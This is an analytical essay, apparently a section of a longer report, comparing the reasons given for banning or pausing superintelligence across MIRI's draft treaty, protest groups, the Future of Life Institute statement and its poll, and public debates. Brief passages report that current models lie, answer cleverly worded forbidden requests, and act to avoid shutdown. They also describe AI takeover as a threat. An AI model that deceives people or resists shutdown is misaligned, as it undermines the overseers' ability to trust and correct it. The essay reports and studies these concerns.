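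The annotated draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. This makes the central prohibition hard to oppose, since almost nobody wants to permit such AI. More controversially, the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A company that did such training only to make a better translator would therefore be breaking the treaty in the same way as one trying to build superintelligence.

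### Inspectors and last resorts

A new body, the International Superintelligence Agency, would enforce these limits. Each country would have 120 days to find its large chip clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. The agency would monitor how the chips were used and observe any transfer of them. If it suspected a secret site, a majority of its 15-member council could order an inspection, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Governments would also gather intelligence with their own satellites and spies, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, few enough that interviewing them would be useful.

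These measures work best against cheating by members. For governments that openly defy the treaty or never join, the draft provides "Protective Actions". These are based on the same idea as the airstrikes in the TIME article but have many more conditions. Except in emergencies, a country would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could then sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. It would also have to limit harm to civilians and take no territory. The council would review every case.

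The draft justifies these strikes under the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, a legal basis that the 2023 article lacked. This basis is weak, because Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training an AI is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Members would also promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as a provocation. That promise would be valuable between the United States and China, but it would not bind a nuclear power outside the treaty, which would be the most likely to retaliate.

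Scher and colleagues are vaguer on this point in the conference paper. They begin with diplomacy and sanctions, then add that countries could turn to "other means at their disposal".

### From "only" 10% to a ban

The reason given in the draft treaty's preamble is the parties' alarm that superintelligence could lead to "the deaths of all people and the end to all human endeavor". The first half concerns people alive now. The second could refer to the loss of humanity's future, though it could equally mean that everything people are now doing would stop. The preamble doesn't mention children or later generations, which is a little surprising in a treaty, since the UN Charter opens with a wish to save "succeeding generations" from war.

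Scher and colleagues wrote the conference paper for readers who don't accept the book's prediction. They begin with the book, then observe that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and ask how governments should respond if it were "only" that. They answer that a 10% chance is unacceptable, since governments already demand strict safeguards, in the nuclear industry for example, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

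Taken literally, that describes roughly a 1-in-2,000 chance of an accident that kills 4,000 people, or two deaths on average. A 10% chance of killing 8.2 billion people works out to 820 million deaths on average. This comparison counts only deaths and excludes future generations.

It shows that a 10% risk calls for drastic action, but not that the action should be a ban. Governments mostly dealt with the danger of nuclear reactors by licensing and inspecting them. Scher and colleagues therefore need a second premise, that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, including the people who would write the licences. They go through the other options and find each inadequate:

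- If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.
- Better defences might not help against weapons that are much cheaper to use than to stop, possibly including biological ones.
- Using AI to do the safety research requires an AI that is already trustworthy, or at least under control.
- Waiting for clearer warning signs risks passing the danger point, since nobody can tell where it is.

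The second premise is the one critics should challenge, because someone who thinks companies have a good chance of making superintelligence safe could accept the 10% and still prefer strict licensing. The authors argue that alignment is far from guaranteed to succeed, without trying to prove that it will fail. They point out that companies can't yet stop their current models from lying or from giving forbidden answers to cleverly worded requests. At a 10% risk, that is nearly all they need to show, which makes their argument much easier to defend than the book's.

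The lower figure does mean that less harm from enforcement would be justified. Under the illustrative numbers used for the TIME article, in which a treaty adds a 5% chance of a war that kills 5 billion people, this treaty would have to remove about a third of the 10% risk to prevent as many expected deaths as it causes.

Apart from the comparison of fatalities, the paper warns of "human extinction" without saying what the loss would consist of (kind 4). It doesn't invoke children or later generations. It also warns of mass unemployment, war between great powers, terrorism and extreme concentration of power, which its authors think humanity would probably survive. They include these partly because people who don't fear an AI takeover might still support a halt for one of the other reasons.

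### What changed after 2023

The central reason is the same as in the TIME article, that everyone will die and there will be no second try. Yudkowsky's tone has softened somewhat. In 2023 he wrote that he expected everyone to die, whereas the book calls the default outcome lethal but says "the situation is not hopeless". The treaty and the paper are drier, covering thresholds and voting rules without the TIME article's personal details. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement uses still milder language, giving the most likely outcome as "catastrophe" rather than death.

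Some of this reflects a difference between writers. Yudkowsky is not an author of the paper, and policy researchers addressing diplomats would be unlikely to write as he did anyway. The two substantive additions are the long-run future, in the supplement, and harms short of extinction, in the paper, and neither replaces the original reason.

### Whether a long halt would cost more lives than it saved

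Bostrom makes the objection that bears most directly on these reasons. Considering only people already alive, he replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because everyone dies eventually. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the toll from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 people a day. A superintelligence that went well might save many of them.

The strength of this objection depends on the risk of extinction. Deaths at that rate come to about 62 million a year. Suppose, very generously to Bostrom, that a safe superintelligence would prevent all of them and, generously to MIRI, that a halt would remove the whole danger. If the chance of extinction is 95%, a halt would have to last about 125 years before the deaths it allowed outnumbered the lives it saved. If the chance is 10%, that would take only 13 years, and Scher and colleagues want a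 halt that could last for decades. So the "only 10%" argument easily supports stopping now but, on a simple count of living people, not for that long.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the general argument on their page about the benefits of AI, without naming Bostrom. They first reply that delay would cost lives, except that "superintelligence kills exactly the same people". This is a sufficient answer if they are right about the risk, but if the risk is 10%, those people would survive nine times out of ten. Their second reply is stronger. Medical research would continue during a ban, with help from narrow AI, so some of the lives that superintelligence might save would be saved without it. If ordinary research could prevent half of those deaths, the 13 years would become 26. They also recommend preserving the brains of people who die in the meantime so that later medicine can revive them, but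 nobody has revived a preserved brain.

Bostrom also notes that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration although they want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. Scher and colleagues partly answer this by listing conditions for lifting the ban, including a safety field with years of proven success and a consensus that its methods work. They concede that a shorter pause of perhaps five years might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt it would be enough.

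Counting deaths also treats a death at 90 as equal to a death at five. Extinction would kill every child, while most people who die during a halt would be old, so counting the years lost from ordinary lifespans would justify a longer halt. Bostrom could answer that a good superintelligence might let old people live far beyond an ordinary lifespan.

Yudkowsky and Soares have one reply that doesn't depend on these calculations. They say nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. The same objection applies to a ban, because nobody has asked these patients whether they want one.

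## Hunger strikes and street marches, 2025 to 2026

Some campaigners for a halt protested outside AI companies' offices. On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Within a week, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet, who was 25, began hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind in London.

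### What the hunger strikers asked for

In his written statement, copied in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, Reichstadter calls on the company's managers, directors and employees to stop harming society, repair the harm already done, and do everything in their power to end the race to more powerful general AI. These demands don't depend on what other companies do. In person, according to The SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he said he wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives, to use its resources to halt the race through international negotiations, and to have its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explain why he had the right to risk human lives.

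Trazzi asked for less in his statement, copied in *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*. He wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would halt frontier development if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so. Trazzi fainted after about a week and stopped on the advice of two doctors, while Sheremet continued. Reichstadter went 30 days without a response from Amodei and stopped because, as he later said in Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026), his "body was beginning to shut down".

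All three men said they were acting for people alive now. Their statements share an almost identical sentence, in which experts warn that the race endangers "our lives" and those of "our loved ones". Sheremet and Trazzi evidently adapted Reichstadter's text, so the statements are not independent evidence of each man's motives. Reichstadter's unscripted remarks are better evidence. He told The SF Standard that Anthropic's technology endangered "my life", "my children's lives" and everyone in society. *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025) reports that in November he said he would do whatever it took, nonviolently, because his children's lives and future were at stake.

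The statements offer little argument for the danger beyond the fact that experts have warned of it. Sheremet adds that Hassabis signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Having acknowledged the risk puts Hassabis in an awkward position, though his signature doesn't prove that the risk is real. He could still reply that rivals would carry on if his company stopped. Unlike Reichstadter's demand, Trazzi's addresses that reply because it is conditional.

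### Stop AI's permanent ban

Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner founded the protest group Stop AI in 2024. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's separate American organisation, had expelled them from PauseAI for favouring illegal protests. PauseAI would allow more powerful systems once developers could prove them safe. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on AI that is smarter than people, because it thinks nobody will ever be able to prove such systems safe.

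Its written proposal argues that nobody should build such an AI because no experiment can show that it will stay safe forever. The premise is true, but it is also true of bridges and vaccines, so the argument is incomplete without a reason to think the danger is large.

*Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), a Stop AI organiser's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that machines need temperatures and chemicals that would kill people, that the machines best at securing those conditions would multiply, and that no control system could hold this back indefinitely. It concludes that the risk of extinction exceeds 99% over a long enough period. A reader replied that only a fringe minority believe that figure, even among people who worry about AI.

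The argument depends on the phrase "long enough". A risk of 1% a year passes 99% after about 460 years, by which time nearly all the victims would be people not yet born. The organiser nevertheless urges people to join if they value their own lives and "the lives of those you love". That appeal would still hold at 1% a year, or about a one-in-three chance over 40 years. But the organiser calls the rate unknown, and if it were a thousand times lower, the argument would have almost no bearing on anyone now living.

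Stop AI also proposes that governments destroy existing general-purpose models as capable as GPT-4, disband the companies that make them, and ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The limit on training would start at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the same figure as PauseAI's, and fall to 10<sup>12</sup> for anything that uses neural networks. A single H100 chip performs that many operations in about a thousandth of a second, so the lower limit would outlaw practically every useful neural network. The proposal compares the lower limit to the power of IBM's Watson computer, which suggests that Stop AI confused a computer's speed with the total computation in a training run. Stop AI accepts that a quick phase-out might cause "infrastructure collapse", but considers that better than extinction.

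Besides extinction, the reasons given in Stop AI's proposal include mass unemployment, the loss of purpose among people who enjoyed their work, permanent damage to democracy, surveillance, scams and the theft of artists' work. The proposal mentions children once, as possible victims of AI-generated pornography. Stop AI also cites a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to prevent superintelligence, and presents its proposed ban as what the public has said it wants.

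In a press release for a July 2025 protest under the slogan "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!", Stop AI (2025) accused OpenAI of knowingly risking "everyone's lives, including the lives of people we love". It also claimed that 2,778 AI researchers had put the chance of extinction at 19%. Fewer than half of them answered the survey's question about extinction, which also covered permanent disempowerment.

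### Pleading necessity

On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's office and sat down in front of it, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026). They had planned since the previous autumn to get arrested and plead necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. In KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, a protester claimed a right "to protect the ones we love" from "an imminent threat to our lives".

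Statements like this are weak evidence of motive, because a defendant pleading necessity has to describe an emergency, and concern for people who might live in a million years would not help. The organiser who wrote the 2024 post was open about this, explaining that the defendants would testify about imminent harms as well as extinction, and that the harm OpenAI was already doing "grounds our Necessity Defense". Reichstadter's remark about his children, made on the courthouse steps in November, is open to the same doubt, though he had said much the same outside Anthropic two months earlier.

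Wynd Kaufmyn, a 68-year-old former professor, was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. One reason she gave was Sam Altman's remark that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us". The computer scientist Stuart Russell testified as an expert witness, but in June 2026 the jury found her guilty on all four counts. The judge dismissed one count on free-speech grounds and sentenced her to two weeks in jail, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Kaufmyn said the verdict "made me disappointed in humans". She and her fellow organisers have since begun directing their protests at City Hall.

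### One demand in San Francisco

Trazzi turned his request to Hassabis into a campaign called Stop the AI Race. Its supporters marched to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI on 21 March 2026, and of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 11 July. Their only demand was that the head of every major AI lab publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world "credibly" does the same. During a pause, people could keep using existing systems, and researchers would move to narrower applications and safety work, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices*.

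The writer Robin Sloan joined the July march largely because he admired this demand. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, called it a rare case of a protest movement with an objective that somebody could meet. A company would have to pause only if its rivals made the same promise, which makes the demand easier to accept but also means that a single refusal releases everyone else. Even if every lab agreed, somebody would have to judge whether the others had stopped, and the demand doesn't specify how long the pause should last.

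In March, Trazzi gave extinction as his reason, telling Campbell (2026) in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* that AI able to automate AI research could improve itself and endanger the human race. By July he had assembled 13 groups. *Michaël Trazzi's quick takes* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants came from the kind of groups that oppose data centres. The wider range of groups brought more reasons. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) lists rising rents, job cuts, existential risk and environmental harm, and the signs it quotes include "Survival over profits" and "Stop slop".

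A pause in training would do little to address some of these complaints. It might slow the building of data centres, but companies would still need them to run their existing models. It would do even less about rents, because under Trazzi's plan the researchers would keep their jobs and still compete for flats.

Sloan's own reason fits the demand better. He thinks nobody properly understands the technology and that society needs years to make sense of it. He also argues that if people can't choose to pause, they are less sovereign than they think, and that this holds even if the danger is smaller than the most worried marchers believe. Under the classification, this is loss of control (kind 5), though he fears losing control to the market.

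On the event page for the second march, Stop The AI Race (2026) promised a peaceful day and added, "Bring your family, bring your dogs!" This shows that the organisers wanted a friendly crowd, but it can hardly be counted as an appeal on behalf of children. Sloan describes a marching band and a robot costume but no children, and a parent who did bring a child may have had nobody to leave them with.

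Later protests asked more of government. On 17 September Stop the AI Race marched to City Hall to ask the mayor and supervisors to declare a local AI emergency. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports that marchers chalked "Extinction is on the table" on the pavement and also complained about data centres' energy use. On 20 October a new organisation, Irreplaceable, held walkouts in 50 American cities to call for a freeze on AI development, so that the public and Congress could set rules first. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that signs outside OpenAI included "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". The first sign is a complaint about consent (kind 7).

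### The London coalition

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI's British branch marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google in coalition with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against harm from current AI products and wants citizens' assemblies to decide how Britain uses AI. The marchers called on AI chief executives to publicly support a pause.

In its press release, PauseAI (2026) quoted Russell, who said that most experts put the chance of extinction from superintelligence at 10 to 50%, and compared building it to "playing Russian roulette with everyone on the planet". One bullet in six chambers is a 17% risk, which is within his range. The range is well above the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but the researchers were not asked to assume that anyone had built a superintelligence.

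Pull the Plug's spokesperson complained in the same release that politicians were giving AI the power to "hurt children, and we didn't get any say in it". Outside Meta's office, a speaker asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies to protect their jobs, their data and "our children". The crowd shouted "no" each time, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The chant referred to the failures of social media. Both remarks name children as people at risk (kind 2) from products already on sale, whereas Yudkowsky and Reichstadter feared that children would die.

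Marchers, like authors, choose their reasons to suit the listener. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a mother who volunteers for the climate group recalls a passer-by asking whether she worried about jobs for her son. She didn't use her son as an argument, and answered that young people adapt better than adults expect. When he asked for her biggest fears, she thought first of warfare and surveillance, but told him about data centres because they were easier to explain to a stranger.

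Other people had different worries. A group of picture-book authors and illustrators objected that AI companies were copying their work and replacing them. A computing graduate, Callum Burns-Curd, feared that an AI might turn him into a paperclip, a reference to Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that converts everything into paperclips. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, presented this variety as a strength, telling the crowd that people with different concerns had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". Their agreement is weaker evidence than he implied. An illustrator who wants payment for her drawings and a graduate who fears extinction do not support each other's reasons, and a pause that satisfied one might not help the other.

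| Where the reasons appeared | Living people (1) | Children (2) | Later generations (3) | Other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger strikers' statements | "Our loved ones" | No | No | 4, 5, 6 |
| Reichstadter's remarks to reporters | Himself and everyone in society | His own children | No | 7 |
| Stop AI's proposal and press release | "Everyone's lives" | Only as victims of fake pornography | No | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
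| San Francisco marches, March and July | "Survival", on a sign | No | No | 4, 5, 6 |
| London march | "Everyone on the planet" | Harm from existing products | No | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

### Crowd sizes and quotations

Accounts of the marches disagree about how many people came. The Spectator's *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (2026), a hostile report, counted 100 people at the opening rally in London, while Extinction Rebellion's volunteer wrote of "thousands". The volunteer's figure is almost certainly too high, since even the organisers claimed no more than 500. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) gives the lowest estimate for the September march in that city.

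| March | Estimates of attendance |
|---|---|
| London, 28 February | 100 at the opening rally (The Spectator); about 300 at the peak, or 500 over the whole day by Pull the Plug's count (Transformer); more than 300 (PauseAI); "thousands" (Extinction Rebellion UK) |
| San Francisco, 21 March | "Dozens" (Campbell); 189 on the event page (Stop The AI Race); nearly 200 (Trazzi, quoted by Financial Express) |
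| San Francisco, 11 July | Over 200 (Hindustan Times); "low hundreds" (Sloan); about 400 (Financial Express) |
| San Francisco, 17 September | About two dozen (Torrez); "dozens" (Africanews) |

All of these crowds were small. Stop AI's strategy relies on research suggesting that a peaceful movement usually wins once it involves 3.5% of the population, or roughly 12 million people in the United States.

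It is even harder to tell how common each reason was, because reporters choose which marchers to quote. Campbell's report on the March protest quotes only Trazzi from the crowd, so extinction is the only reason it includes. Hindustan Times, relaying the San Francisco Chronicle, picked out a student who researches AI and worries that nobody understands how the models work. Transformer's reporter spoke to many more people in London and found that the environment was among the most frequent concerns, which readers could not tell from PauseAI's press release. Such reports can show that somebody at a march held a view, but not what share of the marchers did. An editor would also probably cut a quotation about later generations if the marcher had said something about jobs too. The official demands and statements don't have this problem, although their authors chose them for effect.

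### After the attack on Sam Altman's home

After the firebomb attack of April 2026, both groups had to explain themselves because the suspect had used their online forums. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned all violence, intimidation and harassment. It said the group exists because it believes "everyone deserves to be safe", and it explicitly included Altman, whose company PauseAI most wants to restrain, and his family. This is a living-people reason (kind 1). The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public server over two years, and PauseAI said that none contained an explicit call to violence. Elmore told Goldman that her organisation wanted "democratic change through democratic means".

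In November 2025, callers had told police that Kirchner, a Stop AI leader, was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices. He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another leader in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI said in its statement that it had removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025, though Gazetteer SF still described Reichstadter as affiliated with the group in 2026. It also said its current leaders were deeply committed to nonviolence in action and speech. The suspect in the attack had once asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, received a firm "yes", and stopped posting. Valerie Sizemore, one of the group's leaders, thought the attack made peaceful protest more important, because it would "give people something other than violence to do".

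Stop AI and PauseAI reject violence for somewhat different reasons. In its earlier proposal, Stop AI promised never to turn violent because violence "will not work", citing the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's finding that peaceful campaigns succeed about twice as often as violent ones. Yudkowsky made a similar point about attacks on individuals. That argument alone might not deter someone convinced that a particular attack would succeed. PauseAI's reason, that everyone deserves to be safe, still applies in that case, because it makes an attack on Altman wrong whatever it might achieve.

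## The 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence

About three weeks after Reichstadter ended his hunger strike, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a more drastic demand. Its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls on governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

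The statement came out on 22 October 2025, when AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) and Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) covered it, although the Future of Life Institute's website now dates the press release 27 March 2026. AFP counted more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities among the first signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. The total was almost 65,000 by the end of October, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. By July 2026 it had risen only to 71,390, including 5,000 from the same petition by the campaign group Ekō.

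Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025) that he had invited the head of every American frontier AI company to sign. None did, although Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Tegmark welcomed the contrast because he wanted the public to see the difference between people who hope to win the race to superintelligence safely and people who don't want a race.

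### The concerns listed above the demand

The reasons appear in a short paragraph of context, which begins with the health and prosperity that AI tools might bring. The Future of Life Institute then lists the concerns that superintelligence has raised. The first, "human economic obsolescence", is closest to job loss (present harms, kind 6). Disempowerment and losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control follow, and all are kind 5. National security risks come next and fit none of the eight kinds, since the phrase could refer to deaths, a weaker state or both. The last concern is "even potential human extinction", an unspecified extinction reason (kind 4).

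The 2025 statement mentions extinction, which the 2023 letter did not. The institute presents it as the extreme end of a range of concerns and doesn't explain what would be lost. The paragraph listing these concerns does not mention deaths, children or later generations, and it reports the concerns without arguing for any of them.

Most of the 2025 statement's reasons fit its demand for a ban better than the 2023 letter's reasons fit a six-month pause, because only an AI that outperformed people at nearly everything could make everyone economically obsolete. National security is the exception, because a government worried about its rivals may see it as a reason to build superintelligence first.

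### What eleven signatories said

Besides Tegmark and the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute quoted eleven signatories in its press release.

| Signatory | What they object to | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | AI that could harm people through misalignment or misuse; too little public say | 1, 7 |
| Stuart Russell, computer scientist | A "significant chance" of human extinction | 4 |
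| Yuval Noah Harari, historian | Breaking the "operating system of human civilization" | 5 |
| Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland | Damage to "our common humanity" | 5 |
| Stephen Fry, actor | A power nobody could understand or control | 5 |
| Joseph Gordon-Levitt, actor | AI that would "groom our kids" and hook people on slop, which most people don't want | 2, 6, 7 |
| Johnnie Moore, evangelical leader | Machines that nobody knows how to control | 5 |
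| Walter Kim, evangelical leader | Machines "we cannot control" | 5 |
| Prince Harry | AI that replaces humanity, with no second chance | 5 |
| Jon Wolfsthal, former National Security Council official | Technology as lethal as humanity escaping human control | 5 |
| Mark Beall, former defence official | The extinction that AI researchers warn of | 4 |

Seven of the eleven object to a loss of control, freedom or dignity. Two cite extinction without saying why it would be bad, and two cite the lack of public consent. Living people in general, children and present harms get one mention each. Nobody mentions later generations or the moral status of AI.

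Some of these labels are debatable. Prince Harry's "replace" is ambiguous in the same way as "replace us" in the 2023 letter, and Wolfsthal's "lethal" suggests deaths. Bengio's wish for AI that is "incapable of harming people" barely counts as a reason about living people. Relabelling all three would not add any reasons about the distant future.

Gordon-Levitt's remark about children concerns what chatbots do to them now. The institute's newsletter that month mentioned that Meta had allowed its chatbots to have inappropriate conversations with users as young as eight. This is a good reason to regulate chatbots, but a ban on superintelligence would leave those products on sale. Gordon-Levitt connects the two by claiming that technology companies use "superintelligence" to mean such products, but the institute defines the term differently. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, a broader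 list of demands that repeats the two conditions for superintelligence, deals with the problem more directly. It calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

The institute chose these eleven comments for a press release, so they are a poor guide to what the other signatories think. Supporters writing elsewhere were sometimes blunter. One reader of Tegmark's post defended the statement by writing "I also don't like all of my loved ones being killed", which expresses concern for people alive today more plainly than anything in the official material.

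### Public consent as a separate reason

The statement would keep the ban in place if the public didn't want superintelligence, even if every scientist agreed it was safe. The demand for public buy-in therefore depends on the idea that nobody should change everyone's life this much without their agreement (kind 7), not on how large the danger is.

Medicine has a similar rule about consent. A surgeon who removes a mole from a sleeping patient without asking has wronged the patient, even if the operation was very safe and went perfectly. Likewise, if the chance of extinction were only one in a million, the expected toll would be about 8,200 deaths, which many people would accept for a cure for cancer, but their complaint that nobody asked them would be just as valid.

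Aguirre complained in the press release that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK". Another signatory argued in *The perpetual technological cage* that without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks but not the benefits. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also signed, remembered hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" or people would be angry and not let it be built. His recollection suggests that some people in the industry also thought the public could stop them. It also shows a weakness in the condition of public buy-in, since good advertising might secure it without anybody understanding the risk.

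"Buy-in" is also weaker than consent. A patient decides only for themselves, but if 80% of people welcomed superintelligence, the other 20% would have to live with it too. The statement's requirement is closer to democratic approval, and it doesn't specify how large a majority would be enough or which countries would count. Approval by Americans would not decide the question for the Bangladeshi textile worker Barten and Meindertsma had in mind.

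One reader of Tegmark's post liked the safety condition but refused to sign because of the condition on public support. The reader, who had lived in California for decades and distrusted direct democracy, listed good things that people had once opposed, including the smallpox vaccine, seatbelts, unleaded petrol and microwave ovens. Another person replied that the condition doesn't require a referendum, only some way for humanity to have a collective say. The vaccine example is a fair warning that a public veto can lead to deaths. But people could choose not to use a microwave oven, and a government could repeal an unpopular seatbelt law. There is a stronger case for asking the public before building superintelligence, because nobody could opt out of it or reverse the decision if it escaped control.

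This argument concerns people alive now, because nobody can ask later generations what they want. Nobody can poll small children either, though their parents usually decide for them.

### What the poll found

The institute had surveyed 2,000 adults in the United States, but Aguirre described this as asking humanity and added that "they think it's unacceptable". According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm surveyed people online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, recruited them by text message and through panels, and weighted the results to match the national population. The margin of error is 2.2 percentage points.

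Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that many researchers think such systems could arrive within months or weeks of expert-level AI, that proponents expect enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks. The description is reasonably balanced, but many respondents were probably forming an opinion on the spot.

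The institute publicised three results:

- 5% want companies to develop superhuman AI "as quickly as possible".
- 64% want nobody to develop it under present conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks this down into 30% who think nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe.
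- 73% support slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI.

Tegmark cited the first result as showing that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure counts everyone outside the 5%, including 16% whose position the pollster called ambiguous and about 11% who would let companies develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. The press release also equates the 5% with support for the status quo, but many people would say that normal business processes are the status quo. Under that definition, the 5% and the 11% both support the status quo, for a total of 16%, which is still a small minority.

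The 64% figure is better evidence of support for a ban, though nearly half of those people would keep the ban even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. The 73% figure is weaker evidence because respondents could support several approaches at once. Regulating AI like ordinary software was also among the three most popular options, and 39% of people who used AI daily supported unrestricted development.

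The pollster also asked whether each of six risks was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

| Risk | Share calling it a good reason |
|---|---|
| Potential extinction of humanity | 66% |
| AI becoming impossible to control | 66% |
| Replacement of human decision-making | 65% |
| Power concentrated in whoever creates it | 65% |
| Systems improving beyond human intervention | 64% |
| Transformation of human society and values | 61% |

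The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents "replacement" and "extinction" as the top reasons in a heading, but the first five reasons are tied, since they differ by less than the margin of error. Respondents rated a list they were given, so the scores don't show which risks they would have thought of themselves. In a YouGov poll that the institute cites as similar, 74% were concerned about AI concentrating power in technology companies, but only 37% about it ending the human race. People can evidently agree that extinction would be a good reason to stop without being worried that it will happen.

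Twenty-three percent of respondents called extinction a "bad" reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some may think the risk is imaginary, and others may have misread the question and chosen "bad" to describe extinction itself.

Among the highest scorers on a quiz about current AI, 79% called extinction a good reason for a ban, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. But the quiz gave marks for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Anyone who had followed the arguments for a ban would have done well on those questions, which may explain part of the gap.

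The poll's six risks do not include the respondent's own death, the deaths of children or the loss of later generations, so it cannot show what people thought would be lost if humanity went extinct. Humanity's long-run future came up mainly as a reason to build superhuman AI, and 56% thought space exploration and colonisation was a good reason to develop it.

### Objections to the ban

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed the statement in a debate with Tegmark (Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). He argued that a law would have to define superintelligence, and that any definition would also outlaw useful systems. He imagined an AI that solves the outstanding problems in mathematics, speeds up science and beats every human at legal reasoning and coding, without endangering anybody. An OpenAI employee who commented on Tegmark's post also found the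 statement too vague, and feared that a ban would drive companies and countries to develop AI in secret. The institute's wording is loose. It describes superintelligence as outperforming people at "essentially all" cognitive tasks in the statement's preamble, but at only "most" of them in the press release.

Tegmark answers, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* (2025), that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Others have since filled in some details. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI's researchers, presents their plan as one form the prohibition could take.

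In the debate, Tegmark went further and said that the law needn't define superintelligence at all. Companies would have to convince independent experts that a powerful system met safety standards, as drug makers must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This deals with the problem of definition but changes the proposal, and Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now describing a licensing regime. It also drops public consent, since the FDA's experts weigh a medicine's benefits against its harms without a public vote.

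Ball's other main objection was that nobody can tell whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. A ban would therefore need to exempt approved researchers, who would then have a monopoly, perhaps as a global cartel run by governments. He said he would have kept quiet about a statement that simply opposed ever building superintelligence. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed the statement's conditions were there to win over people like Ball. The blogger Scott Alexander asked why even Ball's version of the ban would be worse than doing nothing. Ball has found a real problem for anyone who hopes to lift the ban one day, and the statement doesn't address it.

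Ball would mostly rely on lawsuits, with standards developing gradually from experience. When Tegmark asked whom a company would pay "if we're all extinct", Ball conceded that liability doesn't help in that case, though he found the evidence for extinction unpersuasive. Tegmark said that a nuclear war might kill 99% of Americans and leave about three million, whereas losing control of superintelligence would be "game over". This closely resembles Parfit's comparison, and a longtermist could have added the generations who might descend from those three million. Tegmark, like Yudkowsky, used the comparison only to argue that nobody could learn from the mistake.

 

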